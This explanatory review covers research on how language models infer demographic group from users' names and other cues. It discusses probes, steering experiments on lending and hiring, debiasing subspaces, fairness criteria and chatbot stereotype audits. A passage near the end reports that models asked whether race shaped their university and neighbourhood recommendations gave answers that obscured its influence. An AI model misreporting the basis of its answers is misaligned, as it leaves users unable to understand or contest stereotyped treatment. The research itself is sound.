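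But the names also conveyed class. One model judged Black names to be of lower socioeconomic status in 93% of its ratings, while another, Qwen, never did. None of the four models gave a White name a lower-status rating. Hispanic names suggested foreign birth in 70% of one model's ratings and 100% of another's, compared with at most 10% for Black and White names. Morla and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for Hispanic names as effects of race.

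They also asked ten volunteers to rate the same names. The volunteers identified every name's race as intended. They rated Black names as lower status 56% of the time and never rated White names that way. In 95% of ratings, they took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born. Ten people recruited by the researchers can't represent the public, but their answers suggest that the first model exaggerated a class association that people do have, and that Qwen either lacked it or did not express it. Models differ so much that ratings from one may not apply to another. Morla and colleagues caution that using a model's ratings to judge what names convey is circular, because the ratings may reflect the same associations that the benchmark is trying to measure.

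Researchers can also test for such associations indirectly. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a word association test, in which a model matches each word to one of two names. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch associated with young people and with migrant backgrounds. The models tended to match its words to names that suggest a migrant background. Models with stronger associations on this test also tended to give more stereotypical answers when asked directly (a correlation of 0.58).

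Some researchers call this kind of test a measure of implicit bias. But when 40 Dutch speakers took it, they sorted every word stereotypically in 100 of 160 rounds, which suggests that they had noticed the two categories and answered deliberately. The study therefore calls the test indirect rather than implicit. The same caution applies to models, because a prompt to choose between two names is still a question about what the names suggest.

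## Whether models infer group membership unasked, and whether they use it

A model that can correctly identify the likely race of someone called Lakisha when asked may not infer it while assessing her mortgage application. To check whether it does, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, during a task that doesn't ask about race.

Information about race in the activations would still not show that the model uses it. A bank's records include every applicant's phone number, but its lending formula may ignore them. To show that a name leads a model to discriminate through a stereotype, one has to establish five things:

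1. The model's activations differ according to the group that a name suggests.
2. The difference is about the group, and not just about letters or tokens.
3. The difference can change the model's output.
4. The difference does change the output in ordinary use.
5. It does so because the model associates the group with a trait, such as being likely to default on a loan.

The evidence becomes weaker further down the list.

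### Reading a group from activations

At one layer and one token, a model's activations form a list of numbers, h, usually a few thousand long. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from this list. The most common kind gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and turns the total into a probability:

P(female | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to examples with known answers and leave the language model unchanged. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and moving h in that direction raises the probability.

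Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on 2,500 synthetic messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. One message, "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", mentions a neighbour so that the probe learns to separate the user from other people. They applied the probes to messages in which the user gave only a name. In Magistral, a French model, the gender probe scored a typically female first name as more female than a typically male one in 98.9% of comparisons. The race probe did almost as well with surnames typical of Black and White Americans, at 98.4%, and three other models showed the same pattern. Nobody had asked about gender or race, so this is strong evidence of latent inference, at least for names that clearly suggest a group.

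The inference also depends on the surrounding text. An, Baumler and colleagues found in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* that models' internal gender representations of first names correlate with real-world statistics, but shift when a stereotypically feminine or masculine occupation appears with the name.

A model can infer a user's group without revealing it in its answers. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested three models on 14,000 conversations with simulated users. In some, the user never stated an identity but asked about foods (such as miso soup), drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a group. With stereotypically Asian topics, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. The figures for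 Meta's Llama 3.1 were 24.6% and 0%. But when the user asked "What is my race?", or the equivalent for another attribute, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time.

None of these cues, such as miso soup, was a name, so the experiment does not show what models infer from a name like Emily. Neplenbroek and colleagues also inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" before reading the activations, which may have led the model to infer a race that it would not have inferred unasked.

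### What probes can miss or mislabel

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may differ from the property in its label. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) describes separate probes for explicit racial labels and for indirect cues such as a patient's language or country. The neurons identified by the two kinds of probe only partly overlapped. The indirect probe for White patients pointed towards words such as "Russia", because Russian was the most frequent language among White patients in the data.

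Probes can also fail on text unlike their training data. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that stated a user's attributes, as Neplenbroek and colleagues had done. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on that kind of text.

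This comparison covered 13 attributes, including gender but not race. For natural conversations, Holmov and colleagues used the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user as the correct labels. A low score could therefore mean that the probe misread the activations, or that the model's answers did not match what its activations contained. Still, the result is a reason not to take Gemma's 98.8% literally.

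Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes transferred from explicit statements to names, but their messages were short and synthetic, and a name that appears once in a long conversation may be harder to detect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, conversation history and explicit labels, and finds that conclusions about personalization and bias vary with the cue used. A finding about hobbies or stated race is therefore only weak evidence about names.

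### Subtracting one applicant from another

Researchers can compare a model's activations for two prompts that differ only in the name, without training a probe. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) did this in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one used a name from a list of 15 Black-associated names and the other a name from a list of 15 White-associated names. They prompted the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to act as an expert mortgage underwriter and answer only A for approve or B for deny.

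The model approved 27.13% of the applicants with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. It gave the two names different decisions in 22 pairs, or about one in 70, approving only the White name in 12 and only the Black name in 10. The software always took whichever answer, A or B, had the higher score, so these differences probably don't reflect random variation between runs. The name changed these decisions, but not consistently against either group. Approval rates rose with credit score, so the model was responding to the applications. The gap between the two scores, a measure of the model's confidence, did not differ significantly by race.

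Tripathy and Buckmann then took the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and computed a mean-difference vector for each layer:

μ = (1/N) × Σᵢ (hᵢ,Black − hᵢ,White)

Here N is the number of pairs, and hᵢ,Black and hᵢ,White are the activations for the two applications in pair i. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of the effects specific to individual names and keeps what distinguishes the Black names as a group from the White ones.

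The length of μ grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal as it processes the application and suppresses it at the end, as a kind of fail-safe.

This conclusion goes further than the measurements support. At both layer 24 and layer 46, μ was only about 1% of the size of the activations, so most of its growth between those layers reflects growth in all the activations. The drop at the end may come from the rescaling that models such as Gemma apply to their activations just before the output. If the last layer had removed the racial difference, the activations for the two applications in a pair should have become more similar there, but their similarity dipped slightly. The safer conclusion is that a small difference between the two sets of names persists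 through the model without producing a gap in approvals.

### Whether the difference is only about tokens

Lakisha and Emily consist of different tokens, so their activations would differ even in a model that knew nothing about race.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment provides the best evidence against this explanation. They trained their probes on statements such as "I'm a woman", so the probes could not have learned which letters or tokens are typical of women's names. A probe could classify names correctly only if the model represented a typically female name partly the same way as an explicit statement that the user is a woman.

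As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting mean-difference vectors were much shorter, and adding them to the activations changed far fewer decisions. So an arbitrary change of name does not have the same effect as a change from a White name to a Black one.

But the placebo test rules out only the quirks of individual names, not the other traits that a group's names share. When both names in each pair come from the same list, differences such as token count tend to cancel out across pairs, so the average vector is likely to be short. These differences need not cancel when one list is Black and the other White. If the Black names are rarer, split into more tokens or suggest a lower class, μ will include those differences as well as race. An and Rudinger found separate effects of race and token count in older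 models, so both could easily contribute to μ.

Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning, to try to identify what the difference contains. In the four layers of Gemma 3 they examined, none of the features that varied most with the race of the name had an obvious racial meaning. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too coarse to isolate it. Calling μ a "race" vector is therefore an inference from how Tripathy and Buckmann chose the names.

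### What steering shows

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations and checking whether the output changes. If μ were meaningless noise, adding it should have no systematic effect. Tripathy and Buckmann replaced the activations h at one layer with

h′ = h + d × α × μ

where d is +1 to steer towards the Black names and −1 to steer towards the White names, and α sets the strength.

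The test used 100 pairs of applications. Before steering, the model approved 32 of the applications with White names and 31 of those with Black names. Steering the 32 approved applications with White names towards the Black names in layers 18 to 24, at the highest strength, turned nearly all of them into denials. The same intervention in early or late layers had little effect.

If the model simply treated a Black name as a sign of risk, steering towards Black should cause denials and steering towards White should cause approvals. The table compares this prediction with the results.

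| Original application | Steered towards | Prediction if Black names signal risk | Result in Gemma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White name, approved | Black | Denials | Nearly all became denials |
| Black name, approved | White | No change | Little change |
| White name, denied | Black | No change | Little change |
| Black name, denied | White | Approvals | Little change |

Three of the four results fit the prediction, but steering towards White names did not reverse the model's denials of Black applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as an asymmetric latent bias. Most of the denied applications may also have been too weak for steering to change the decision, since the model turned down more than two-thirds of all applicants.

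The pattern varied between models. In Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, steering worked best on applications with Black names and in later layers. In Llama 3.1, it produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where Llama responded to steering, the combined probability of its two permitted answers fell below 50%, which suggests that steering disrupted the model more than it changed its judgement of the applicant. Before steering, all three models treated the two groups equally.

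Tripathy and Buckmann also took the vectors from layers 40 to 46 of Gemma 3 and added them at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the difference in late layers still contains information relevant to the decision, even though the model no longer responds to steering there. That seems right, but the result does not show that the late signal is more effective. The vector from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, so adding it at the same strength changes the model's activations much more.

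The size of the interventions also limits what the main experiment can show. Changing a White name to a Black one corresponds, on average, to α = 1, but the experiment used values of α from 5 to 40. Since μ was about 1% of the size of the activations, the strongest intervention added a vector about 40% as large as the activations.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let M be the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "deny", and let δ be the change in M from one natural-sized difference. If the effect of steering is proportional to its strength, then

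M′ = M + α × δ

Suppose M = 2 and δ = −0.1. Changing the name reduces the margin from 2 to 1.9, and the model still approves the loan. Steering with α = 40 reduces the margin from 2 to −2, and the model denies the loan. Steering can therefore reverse nearly all decisions even when the natural effect is too small to matter for almost any applicant. Tripathy and Buckmann's comparison of margins suggests that the average natural effect was close to zero.

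Large interventions can also change a model's answers just by disturbing it. Holmov and colleagues tested this in their own steering experiments by adding random vectors, which flipped 13% of Llama 3.1's answers and 27% of Qwen3's. Disturbance alone probably can't explain the mortgage result, because steering towards the White names left most Black approvals in place. The mortgage experiment is good evidence that the information can affect Gemma's decisions, but doesn't show that it normally does.

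Tripathy and Buckmann argue that auditors should therefore test a model's internal representations as well as its outputs. This is sensible for a lender that plans to retrain the model or change its instructions, because equal treatment under one prompt may not hold after either change. But telling the applicants in this test that the model had discriminated against them would be misleading, because approval rates were practically equal.

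### Whether the information affects ordinary decisions

Better evidence would be a gap that appears without steering and shrinks when the group information is removed, because this method doesn't enlarge the signal. Nguyen and Tan (2025) ran such an experiment with two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*.

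They gave the models an applicant's name, grade average, and number of clubs and strong recommendation letters, and asked whether a university should admit the applicant. In a similar task, they asked whether an employer should make a job offer. They used 100 names for each of four racial groups. Gemma favoured White and Asian names, while Llama favoured Asian and Latino names in hiring.

To locate the information responsible, Nguyen and Tan searched the activations for a subspace, meaning a set of directions. They looked for one in which replacing applicant t's values with those of applicant s has the same effect as giving t the name of s:

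H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

H(t) and H(s) are the two applicants' activations, P keeps the part inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps everything else. In Gemma, this exchange produced the same decision as actually changing the name up to 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring. Guessing would be right about half the time. The best figure for Llama was 72%.

Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. The table shows the percentage of applicants that Gemma accepted before and after.

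| Task | Activations | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | Unchanged | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 | 13.5 |
| Admissions | Averaged in subspace | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 | 5.8 |
| Hiring | Unchanged | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 | 8.6 |
| Hiring | Averaged in subspace | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 5.3 |

The bias score measures how much decisions vary across the four racial versions of an application with the same qualifications, from 0 for no variation to 50 for an even split. It fell by 57% for admissions and 37% for hiring. Because the score also counts changes that do not consistently favour any group, it stayed above 5 in hiring even though the acceptance rates became nearly equal. The gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates fell from 7.5 points to 1.5 in hiring and from about 12 to about 5 in admissions,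 where its direction reversed.

The effect depended on the particular subspace. Averaging all the activations at that layer barely reduced the bias score in admissions and more than tripled it in hiring. Instructing Gemma not to discriminate raised the score to 19.6 in admissions and 20.3 in hiring. Yan, Wu and Le, who study film recommendations, note that Karvonen and Marks had similar success in hiring tasks by removing race and gender directions.

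This is the clearest evidence here that information from names affects ordinary decisions. However, Nguyen and Tan wanted to study the cause of gaps between groups, so they chose prompts on which the models showed them, and their results don't measure how common such gaps are. Their method also looked for whatever reproduces the effect of changing a name, without using racial labels, so the subspace may contain information about class, gender or familiarity as well as race. It covered 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, which is large enough to include such information.

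The subspace also did not work reliably outside the original prompt. A subspace found in the admissions task reduced racial bias in hiring too, from 7.3 to 2.7 on a new sample. But when the admissions prompt presented the applicant's details as a bulleted list, averaging within the subspace made the model reject nearly everyone. The method was weaker in Llama, where it reduced bias by 32% in admissions and failed in hiring.

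Names can also affect what models suggest to users. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, without any steering, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names as to users with male-sounding names. It suggested jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with male-sounding names.

Implicit personalization is when a model guesses a user's characteristics from indirect cues and changes its answer to fit them. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried to locate the activations responsible for it. They gave five models matched conversations with and without cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and then asked for five films. Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues that the user was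 White changed them in none.

For each pair of conversations, Yan and colleagues measured how far the cue shifted the activations in the layers that mattered most. When a cue clearly affected the recommendations, larger shifts in the activations generally went with larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations as high as 0.87. The correlations were much weaker when the recommendations hardly changed.

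They then reduced the activations along the average direction of the movement, v, which has length 1:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α = 1 removes the component along v, while α = 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large. At α = 5, the share of films associated with the user's suggested race fell by 12.8 percentage points in Qwen3 in conversations that also contained cues about age. Using a random direction instead of v had almost no effect. Because α = 5 adds a strong opposite signal as well as removing the original one, the experiment's largest effects can't show how much the original signal contributed.

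Trying to remove a model's guess about the user can also backfire. When users had stated their identity but discussed topics associated with another group, Neplenbroek and colleagues could steer the models back towards the stated identity. But when users had not stated their identity, steering towards "no information" generally made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in answers to indirect questions. One of these questions was a request for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama set the story among Korean street food and K-pop, even though it rarely named a race when asked directly.

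### Whether a stereotype is responsible

A name may change a model's decision through a stereotype or for another reason. A model could favour Connor over Lakisha because it infers that Lakisha is probably Black and associates Black applicants with poor performance. It could also be responding to perceived class, or associate certain names directly with success, regardless of race. An experiment could separate these explanations by suppressing only the association between Black applicants and poor performance, then checking whether the gap between the names shrinks.

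One of Nguyen and Tan's results suggests that inferred race does not fully explain how Gemma responds to names. When the prompt included names, Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. When the prompt stated the applicant's race instead, it admitted 19% of White applicants and 57% of Black applicants. If Gemma had only inferred race from the name and responded to it as it did to stated race, both prompts should have favoured the same group. Safety training may have taught Gemma to avoid disadvantaging Black applicants when a prompt mentions race, or the names may have conveyed other information that affected its decisions more.

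Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's evidence fits a stereotype better. When users stated their occupation, the probes' gender readings correlated with the real share of women in that occupation, with coefficients from 0.79 to 0.87 in three models. Women's names and jobs held mostly by women therefore lie in a similar direction in the activations. A name could plausibly affect a career recommendation through that direction, but the correlation does not show that the model uses it this way.

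They also tested career advice from GPT-5, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. It declined over 98% of requests for advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when its memory mentioned a sport associated with men, it chose the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases, compared with 62.5% for sports associated with women. GPT-5 may have inferred the user's gender from the sport, or it may have matched the sport to the job directly, since someone who likes one physical activity might enjoy another.

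Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a model recommending films about Black culture after a user mentions Kwanzaa may just be continuing the topic, without inferring anything about the user's identity. A name such as Lakisha would make a cleaner test because it doesn't introduce a topic for the model to continue.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a link between groups and a trait. They wrote one set of sentences in which a user sounds like an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another in which the user sounds like a beginner. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the beginner average from the expert average to get an expertise vector, e. A person's expertise score is how far the activations extend along it:

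E = (h · e) / ‖e‖

where ‖e‖ is the length of e. Steering along e made the models' answers to professional questions more complex, and steering the other way made them simpler. Scores were also usually higher when users had an occupation relevant to their question, so the vector seems to capture something like competence.

When Fuentes and Mueller then changed only the user's stated race, gender or income, the scores changed too, although none of these affects a person's expertise. Gemma 2 2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, so the differences did not follow one familiar stereotype. The complexity of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender. Adding a relevant occupation usually narrowed the differences in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3, but often widened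 them in Gemma 2 9B.

In their hiring experiment, the models assessed 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender. Steering towards expertise raised Gemma 2 2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering away from it lowered the rate to 24.8%. The expertise scores also differed by race and gender, so the models associated groups with competence, and their representations of competence could affect hiring. Even so, hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

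The differences in expertise scores may have been too small to change many decisions, or other information in the résumés may have outweighed them. In Llama 3, the vector may not have measured competence in this task, because the candidates the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

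## When adapting to a user's name becomes stereotyping

Suppose a user named Yuki Tanaka asks a chatbot what to cook for dinner. The model may infer from the name that Yuki is probably Japanese without changing its answer. If it suggests grilled mackerel but would have suggested something else to a user named David Miller, it has adapted its answer to the name. Stereotyping means treating a generalisation about a group as true of a particular person, for example by assuming that Yuki already has miso paste at home. Prejudice means judging a person worse because of their group, for example by giving Yuki's cover letter a lower mark because the model associates Japanese names with poor English.

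Any adaptation based on a name alone relies on a generalisation, so the line between adapting and stereotyping is a matter of degree. If a model suggests five dishes to a user named Yuki, including one Japanese dish allows for the possibility that Yuki dislikes Japanese food or isn't Japanese, while making all five Japanese does not. A stereotype can also be flattering, as when a model infers from the name that Yuki is good at maths. Even an accurate generalisation about a group doesn't justify judging one of its members more harshly. If Japanese applicants did write weaker English on average, marking down Yuki's well-written letter for that reason would still be statistical discrimination, because the lower mark would be based on group membership.

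Researchers also distinguish representational harm, which concerns how people are portrayed (as in stories where every nurse is a woman), from allocative harm, which concerns what people receive, such as a loan or useful advice. The two need not occur together. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Neumann and colleagues in which telling a model that the user was a man produced more representational bias, while telling it that the user liked action films and sports produced more allocative bias.

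### Four test cases

Whether an adaptation is acceptable depends largely on whether the user's race, ethnicity or gender is relevant to the request, how reliably the name indicates it, and whether the model could ask the user instead.

A reference letter in English usually needs a pronoun, so gender is relevant when a user requests one for a colleague. If the colleague is named Emily, "she" is very likely to be right. The guess is much less reliable for a Leslie or a Yuki, and the model can ask the user, write "they" or repeat the name. Writing "she" isn't stereotyping, because it assumes nothing about what women are like, but a wrong pronoun can still hurt the colleague.

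A recipe suggestion is harder to judge. Ancestry has some connection with what people cook, but the suggestion should suit the user's own taste, which the model can easily ask about. A user can ignore a bad suggestion, but a stereotype about taste could affect the health of someone who follows such advice regularly. Wei, Zhou and colleagues found in *Yuki Gets Sushi, David Gets Steak?* that models recommended meals with significantly more of the nutrients that dietary standards advise limiting when the names suggested Black, Hispanic or male people.

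Group membership is irrelevant to what salary someone should request, so it doesn't matter how reliably a model infers it from a name. If Emily asks what salary to request, a model might correctly infer that she is a woman and correctly associate women with lower average pay. Recommending a lower figure on that basis would still be prejudice as defined above, and would help preserve the pay gap.

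Medicine provides the best case for taking group membership into account. Sickle cell disease, for example, is much more common among people with ancestry in sub-Saharan Africa than among people with only northern European ancestry. But a name is a poor way to find out someone's ancestry. Suppose that a disease affects 1 in 400 people in group A and 1 in 20,000 people outside it, and that 53% of people with a certain surname belong to A, as in the case of Black Americans named Jackson. The risk for someone with this surname is then

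0.53 × 1/400 + 0.47 × 1/20,000 ≈ 1/740

This figure is correct on average, but it understates the risk for members of A by almost half and overstates it for everyone else by a factor of 27. Asking about ancestry or family history would be much more informative.

The model can also give information that covers more than one group. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness with nausea is a heart attack symptom in many women, though it might not signal an emergency in most men. A chatbot that mentions this to everyone doesn't need to guess the user's gender from their name.

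### The case for adaptation and the case against

People who favour adaptation argue that a good answer depends on who is asking. OpenAI states in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) that it wants ChatGPT to tailor answers to users' preferences without introducing harmful bias. Weeber and colleagues cite earlier evidence that answers are more helpful when tailored to attributes such as gender or race.

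An answer that ignores the user's identity is not necessarily neutral either. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that when a request for university recommendations gave no sign of the user's identity, models suggested prestigious institutions that have historically admitted mostly White students. A Black student who wants to attend a historically Black college might be better served by a model that takes race into account.

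The case against adaptation is that users don't request it simply by giving their names. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) warn in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that treating names as indicators of identity can lead a model to assign people to the wrong culture and oversimplify complex identities. Someone named Garcia may have roots in Mexico, Spain or the Philippines, or may have taken a spouse's surname. Kantharuban and colleagues object that users who reveal their race unintentionally may receive stereotyped recommendations without knowing why, and so have less control over the result.

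These arguments are mostly about different users. The first is strong for a student who writes "keep in mind that I am Black", but weak for one who only signs a message "Lakisha". If a model uses a name at all, the safest use is probably to widen the range of suggestions, because a wrong guess then does the user little harm.

### Counterfactual fairness

In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a formal criterion, counterfactual fairness, for deciding when group membership has improperly affected an output. Let A be a person's group, X the other information that the system has about them, and Ŷ the system's output. U stands for background factors that group membership doesn't affect. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every output y and every alternative group a′,

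P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the probability of an output for a person as they are. The right side is the probability for the same person if they had belonged to another group. U stays the same, but anything that depends on group membership changes, which may include the person's school, neighbourhood and way of writing. Calculating the right side requires a causal model of what group membership affects.

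A name-swap audit tests something much narrower:

P(Ŷ = y | name n, text x) = P(Ŷ = y | name n′, text x)

A chatbot that ignored names but gave worse advice to people who write in African American English would pass a name-swap test. It would fail Kusner and colleagues' criterion if the causal model included an effect of race on dialect. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their own name swaps have this limit, since groups differ in how they write and what they write about.

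Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection applies directly to counterfactual fairness, because this criterion compares a person with the same person of a different race. Good answers can also fail this criterion. A student who asks about historically Black colleges might not have asked if she had been White, so the model's answer depends on her race. And a system can satisfy the criterion by giving everyone equally bad advice. The criterion therefore works best for questions whose correct answer does not depend on the group, such as the salary question, and works poorly for questions about recipes and medical risks.

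### How chatbots treat named users

Pawar and colleagues put 900 names from 30 cultures into requests for suggestions and checked whether the models' answers reflected an assumed cultural background. They often did, though the extent varied by culture and topic. When several cultures shared a name, the answers tended not to reflect that variety. These results are clear evidence of inference and adaptation as defined above. Whether a particular answer also stereotypes the user depends on how far it allows for a different background.

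Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI directly measured harmful stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT can store a user's name between conversations, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first message of real chats and generated new answers to it with different stored names. One message was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. When the user's name was Anthony, 95% of the answers were about engineering, but when it was Ashley, they split almost evenly between the two subjects.

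A second model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of answers, one for each group. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, or the reverse, would represent a harmful stereotype. Because answers vary from run to run, stereotypical pairs can occur by chance. Eloundou and colleagues therefore scored each message as

h = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses the stereotype)

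If Ashley gets education projects 50% of the time and Anthony gets them 5% of the time, and GPT-4o labels every such contrast harmful, the score is 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45. If both users get education projects 50% of the time, the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

OpenAI reports an average rate of harmful stereotypes of around 0.1%, rising to about 1% in some domains for older models. Story-writing requests had the highest rate of the tasks tested, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had the most bias. Eloundou and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training greatly reduced bias. In 100,000 random chats with GPT-4o mini, they found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

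An average of 0.1% could reflect strong bias in a few messages rather than slight bias for every user. The average would be the same if one message in 450 behaved like the "ece" message and the rest showed no bias. The figure is also a net rate, in which stereotypical and reverse pairs cancel out, so it doesn't measure the share of chats that contain a stereotype.

The results for race are less certain than those for gender. Eloundou and colleagues had people rate some of the same pairs of answers as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ratings matched the human ratings on the direction of gender stereotypes in 90% of cases, but in only 74% for Black and White users, 68% for Asian and White users, and 42% for Hispanic and White users. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o identified fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, but it may have missed some or applied a different standard from the human raters. GPT-4o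 also rated nearly any difference as harmful when its instructions revealed which group had received each answer, so Eloundou and colleagues hid the groups.

Some differences were not clearly harmful. Stories for users with female names more often had female main characters, which some users might like and others might not. Answers to users with female names were also slightly more likely to use simple language. GPT-4o judged their language simpler in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This result is weak because GPT-4o's ratings of simplicity correlated only weakly with people's ratings. OpenAI still included a first-person fairness evaluation in its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6.

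### Whether a model will admit to adapting

A user who suspects that their name influenced a recommendation could ask the model whether it did. Kantharuban and colleagues tested whether models' responses disclose such influences, though they used cues other than names. They generated 160,000 requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations. Some stated the user's race, some used a dialect associated with a racial group, and some mentioned an activity or organisation associated with one. The four models tested were all from 2024 and included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

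When users asked the models to keep in mind that they were Black, the models recommended neighbourhoods with around 18.5% more Black residents than those recommended to users who revealed nothing. Mentioning organisations and activities associated with Black people had a smaller but still significant effect. When asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the models gave answers that obscured its influence. Users therefore can't rely on a model to reveal a stereotype. These answers aren't necessarily deliberate lies, because a model's account of why it gave an answer may not match the computation that produced it.

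The recommendations also became narrower for some groups. Kantharuban and colleagues compared them with the universities American students actually attend. More than half of White students attend a university that the models recommended to White users, but in every other group, less than 35% of students attend one recommended to their group. The models' explanations also differed, even when dialect was the only cue. They emphasised activism and empowerment for Black users, and music and international links for Asian users. A student who wanted to study chemistry might therefore receive a shorter list of options, with reasons that had little to do with chemistry.

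### Names compared with other cues

These results for dialect and organisations might not apply to names. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (January 2026), Tonneau and colleagues compared four kinds of cue on the same questions. They used 14.8 million prompts in which users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. They chose questions whose correct answers didn't depend on the user's race or gender, so any difference between groups would count as bias. The models, GPT-5.2 and the small open models Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B, could answer only with "yes", "no" or a number.

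The first kind of cue was a first name, such as Tyrone, presented as something the model had stored in its memory. The names came from three published lists, 200 from each. The second was dialect. A model translated the questions into African American English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss", and a native speaker checked the results. The third was an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, and the fourth was an explicit label such as "User is a Black male".

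For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much a cue shifted the model's average answer from its answer without a cue:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

They then checked whether two cues shifted responses to the same questions in the same way. The table shows the correlations between the shifts, averaged over models and tasks. A correlation of 1 means the shifts follow exactly the same pattern.

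| Comparison | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Black names and White names | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations with Black users and with White users | 0.99 |
| Explicit labels for Black users and for White users | 0.89 |
| Two different lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit labels for the same race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues for the same race | 0.70 |
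| Dialect and other cues for Black users | 0.49 |

Giving the model a name changed its answers in much the same way whether the name was associated with Black or White people. The kind of cue made a bigger difference than the user's group. The average correlation was 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of cue, and 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group.

A correlation of 0.99 is not enough to show equal treatment. If a model recommended $500 less for Black names on every salary question, the two sets of shifts would still be perfectly correlated. The method may also exaggerate the similarity between sets of names, because both shifts subtract the same baseline. That baseline averages only a few runs per question, and any random error in it moves both shifts together. In contrast, random variation probably lowers the correlations for dialect, because each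 question had only one dialect version, while the results for names average over many names.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average answers for Black and White users. For names and earlier conversations, the ratio of the two averages tended to be close to 1, meaning little or no difference. Dialect and explicit labels more often produced a gap. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some cues and White users with others.

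This kind of reversal was common. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave significantly different results in opposite directions for race, and the same was true for gender. A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of racial bias in 32.4% of cases, and of gender bias in 22.6%. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, though that doesn't make them right. With so many prompts, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so some of these reversals may matter little to users.

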